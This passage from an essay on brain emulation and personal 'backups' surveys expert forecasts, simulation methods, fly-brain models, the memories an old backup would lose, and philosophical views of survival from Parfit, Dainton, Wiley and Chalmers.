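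But recordings of activity could help in two ways. A recording of the neurons' activity at the last instant would be part of the state snapshot. A recording made weeks earlier would be no use for that, but it could show how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs, which a wiring diagram leaves uncertain. The survey's rise from 40% to 62% concerns only this second use. It is a reason to study someone's neurons while they are alive, but not a reason to think that a copy must begin with the original's last spikes.

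A scan of the brain's structure may also miss things that are stable. Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, tiny bumps on a neuron's branches. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite a finding that in some neurons these spines disappear in the cold and grow back in the same places when the tissue warms. A scan of the cold tissue would show no spines on those neurons, although something in the tissue preserves a record of their positions.

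People who work in biostasis, the preservation of people in the hope of reviving them later, are more confident. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 of them for *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*. Of the 21 who gave a standard answer, 81% agreed that memory lies mainly in connections. The same share said that seeing intact connections in samples of a preserved brain would convince them that it probably still held the person's identity and most long-term memories. Only 43% said electrical measurements would convince them, and 19% said no such measurement would.

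Neither survey settles the question. The neuroscientists' survey drew mostly on conference-goers, only 7% of whom replied, and one of its three researchers works for a biostasis foundation. McKenzie and colleagues expect practitioners to be more optimistic than other scientists, since doubters rarely join the field. Their respondents also disagreed about whether an emulation would count as reviving the person, and no scan could resolve that disagreement.

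### Time steps, and where emulation stands

Programs that simulate spiking neurons usually advance time in steps of 0.01 to 1 ms, so a 100 ms moment of experience in a simulated brain would span 100 to 10,000 steps.

The behaviour of the neurons determines how long a simulation's time steps can be. In one common family of learning rules, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. If two neurons fired 20 ms apart in a simulation with 100 ms steps, both spikes would usually fall in the same step and their order would be lost. The copy would then learn the wrong things, even if its experience changed only ten times a second. Some models also behave differently when the step length changes, so programmers have to make the step short enough that shortening it further makes no difference.

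More realistic models need more computing. Zanichelli and colleagues put the simplest spiking model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, at 4 to 40 calculations per neuron for each simulated millisecond. This model adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires at a threshold. A model that follows the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell membrane takes from a few hundred calculations to well over a thousand. Simulating individual atoms takes so much computing that most runs cover only billionths of a second or less, and Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to emulate even one neuron that way.

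They also distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, the model would probably invent an answer, while an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. By this standard, a diary can't serve as a backup, however detailed it is.

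The most advanced work is on fruit flies. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a fly's brain from its wiring diagram. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by a single constant, according to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a similar model, with 139,255 neurons, controlling a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), an investor's account of the work, says the simulated fly can't form memories because nothing it does changes its connections.

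By September 2026 researchers had also released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which together contain more than 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. People soon posted videos of fly brains playing video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code was available didn't run the full loop from the senses to movement, and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The map gives the number of synapses between neurons but not their exact strengths, their delays or the electrical properties of each cell.

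Each of these models starts from a wiring diagram, not from what the fly was doing when it died, so it is closer to a restart than to a recording. But we can learn little from them about backing up an individual, because one fly's brain is wired much like another's and the behaviour that the models reproduce is mostly innate. Nobody has yet shown that a copy can remember something that only the original had learned.

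Human brains are much further off. Researchers have mapped at most about a cubic millimetre of one down to its synapses, and they had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that piece when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. In the neuroscientists' survey, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of an emulated worm by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. The respondents answered in 2024, before the fly demonstrations and much of the recent progress in AI, which does most of the tracing of neurons through the images.

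### What an old backup leaves out

The backup interval determines how much of the original's life the copy will be missing, not whether the copy works. If the original dies at a random time, the latest backup will on average be half an interval old.

| Age of the last backup | Percepts missing, at ten a second | What else is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a second | 1 | unfinished processing |
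| An hour | 36,000 | perhaps a conversation or a decision |
| A day (16 hours awake) | 576,000 | a day's events, plans, learning and changes of heart |

A backup that records only stable structure would also miss some recent memories. *Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories*, a review, describes how new memories begin in a fragile form and only gradually become stable. An article from the IEET, a think tank, says that learning lasting from seconds to a few days depends on temporary changes to existing synapses, and suggests that only the permanent changes need preserving. That may be enough to preserve the person, but they could lose their memories of the last few days. If a structural scan missed the latest two hours, daily backups would lose 14 hours on average instead of 12. A fixed brain may keep many of the temporary changes, since neuroscientists expect fixation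 to hold proteins in place, but a scanner would have to be able to read them.

In principle, engineers could recover some of the lost time by recording what the person saw and heard after each backup and playing it to the copy. But the copy's simulated brain wouldn't behave exactly as the original brain had, so it might decide to turn left while the recording showed the original turning right. Replaying a lost day would also take a day, unless the copy ran faster than a brain.

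People already lose stretches of memory without anyone thinking they have died. Someone with a concussion may never remember the hours before the accident, and almost everyone forgets most of what happens on an ordinary day. But restoring a backup would erase more than forgetting does. People with severe amnesia can get better at a skill while forgetting every practice session. A pianist restored from yesterday's backup would lose both the memory of today's practice and any improvement from it.

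### The branch line and the sleeping pill

In *Reasons and Persons*, the scanner that leaves Parfit's traveller alive on Earth also damages his heart. He will die within days, while his replica on Mars carries on with his life. Parfit says the dying man is on a branch line. He and the replica share a past up to the scan, but the replica will remember nothing that happens to him afterwards.

Anyone who dies after making a backup is in the same position. If the backup is from midnight and the person dies at noon, they spend those twelve hours on a branch line, even though the copy isn't running yet. Two lives still continue from midnight, one lasting until noon and the other beginning when someone starts the copy.

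Parfit thought that dying on a branch line while a replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival, and he used a real kind of sleeping pill to make this easier to believe. People who take it stay awake for an hour but later remember nothing of the second half-hour. During that half-hour, they are on a short branch line of their own. If they solve a problem, they have to leave themselves a note, as they would for somebody else. Few of us would be afraid to take the pill, so Parfit concludes that we also have little reason to fear a branch line that ends shortly after the scan.

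The person who wakes up after taking the pill has the same brain, which weakens the comparison. The case shows that losing half an hour of memories isn't a kind of death, but it leaves open the disputed question of whether the copy is the person who died.

| View of survival | Copy from a backup a tenth of a second old | Copy from a backup a day old | Sleeping pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological (Parfit) | about as good as ordinary survival | nearly as good, with a day lost | a trivial loss |
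| Phenomenal (Dainton) | the person has died | the person has died | the person survives |
| Branching (Wiley) | continues the person who made the backup | continues the person who made the backup | continues the person who took the pill |

On Parfit's view, a backup preserves less of what matters in survival the older it is, but there is no date at which it becomes too old. A copy made from a thirty-year-old backup would be much like the dying person's younger self. The dying person would be connected to the copy only by what they still share with that younger self, which is far less than a person ordinarily shares with themselves from one day to the next.

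On Dainton's view, the age of the backup makes no difference, because even a copy made from a backup a tenth of a second old doesn't continue the original's stream of consciousness or have the same capacity for consciousness. Someone who takes the pill keeps both and loses only some memories.

Suppose someone makes a backup at midnight and dies at noon. On Wiley's view, the copy can truly say that it was the person who made the backup, but nobody will ever be able to say truly that they were the person alive at noon. The copy would remember the person's whole life except that morning. Because Wiley bases identity on present memories, the lost morning seems unimportant, but this doesn't settle how much a copy could be missing and still count as a continuation.

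Chalmers mentions another view, that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. On this view, a copy started at eleven, while the original was still alive, would be somebody else, but the same copy started after the original died at noon would be the original person. Chalmers notes that some people can't accept that a person's survival should depend on outside facts such as when a copy is started.

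None of these views gives a reason to match the backup interval to the length of a conscious moment. If survival requires the same stream or the same brain, taking a snapshot every 10 ms is no better than taking one every day. If it requires memories, a single percept is too brief to matter. Matching the interval wouldn't help someone who thinks a causal link from each moment to the next is enough, either. If moments last 100 ms, a snapshot 50 ms old still has a 50% chance of missing the start of the latest one. To be sure of missing nothing, they would need a final scan at the very end instead of periodic backups.
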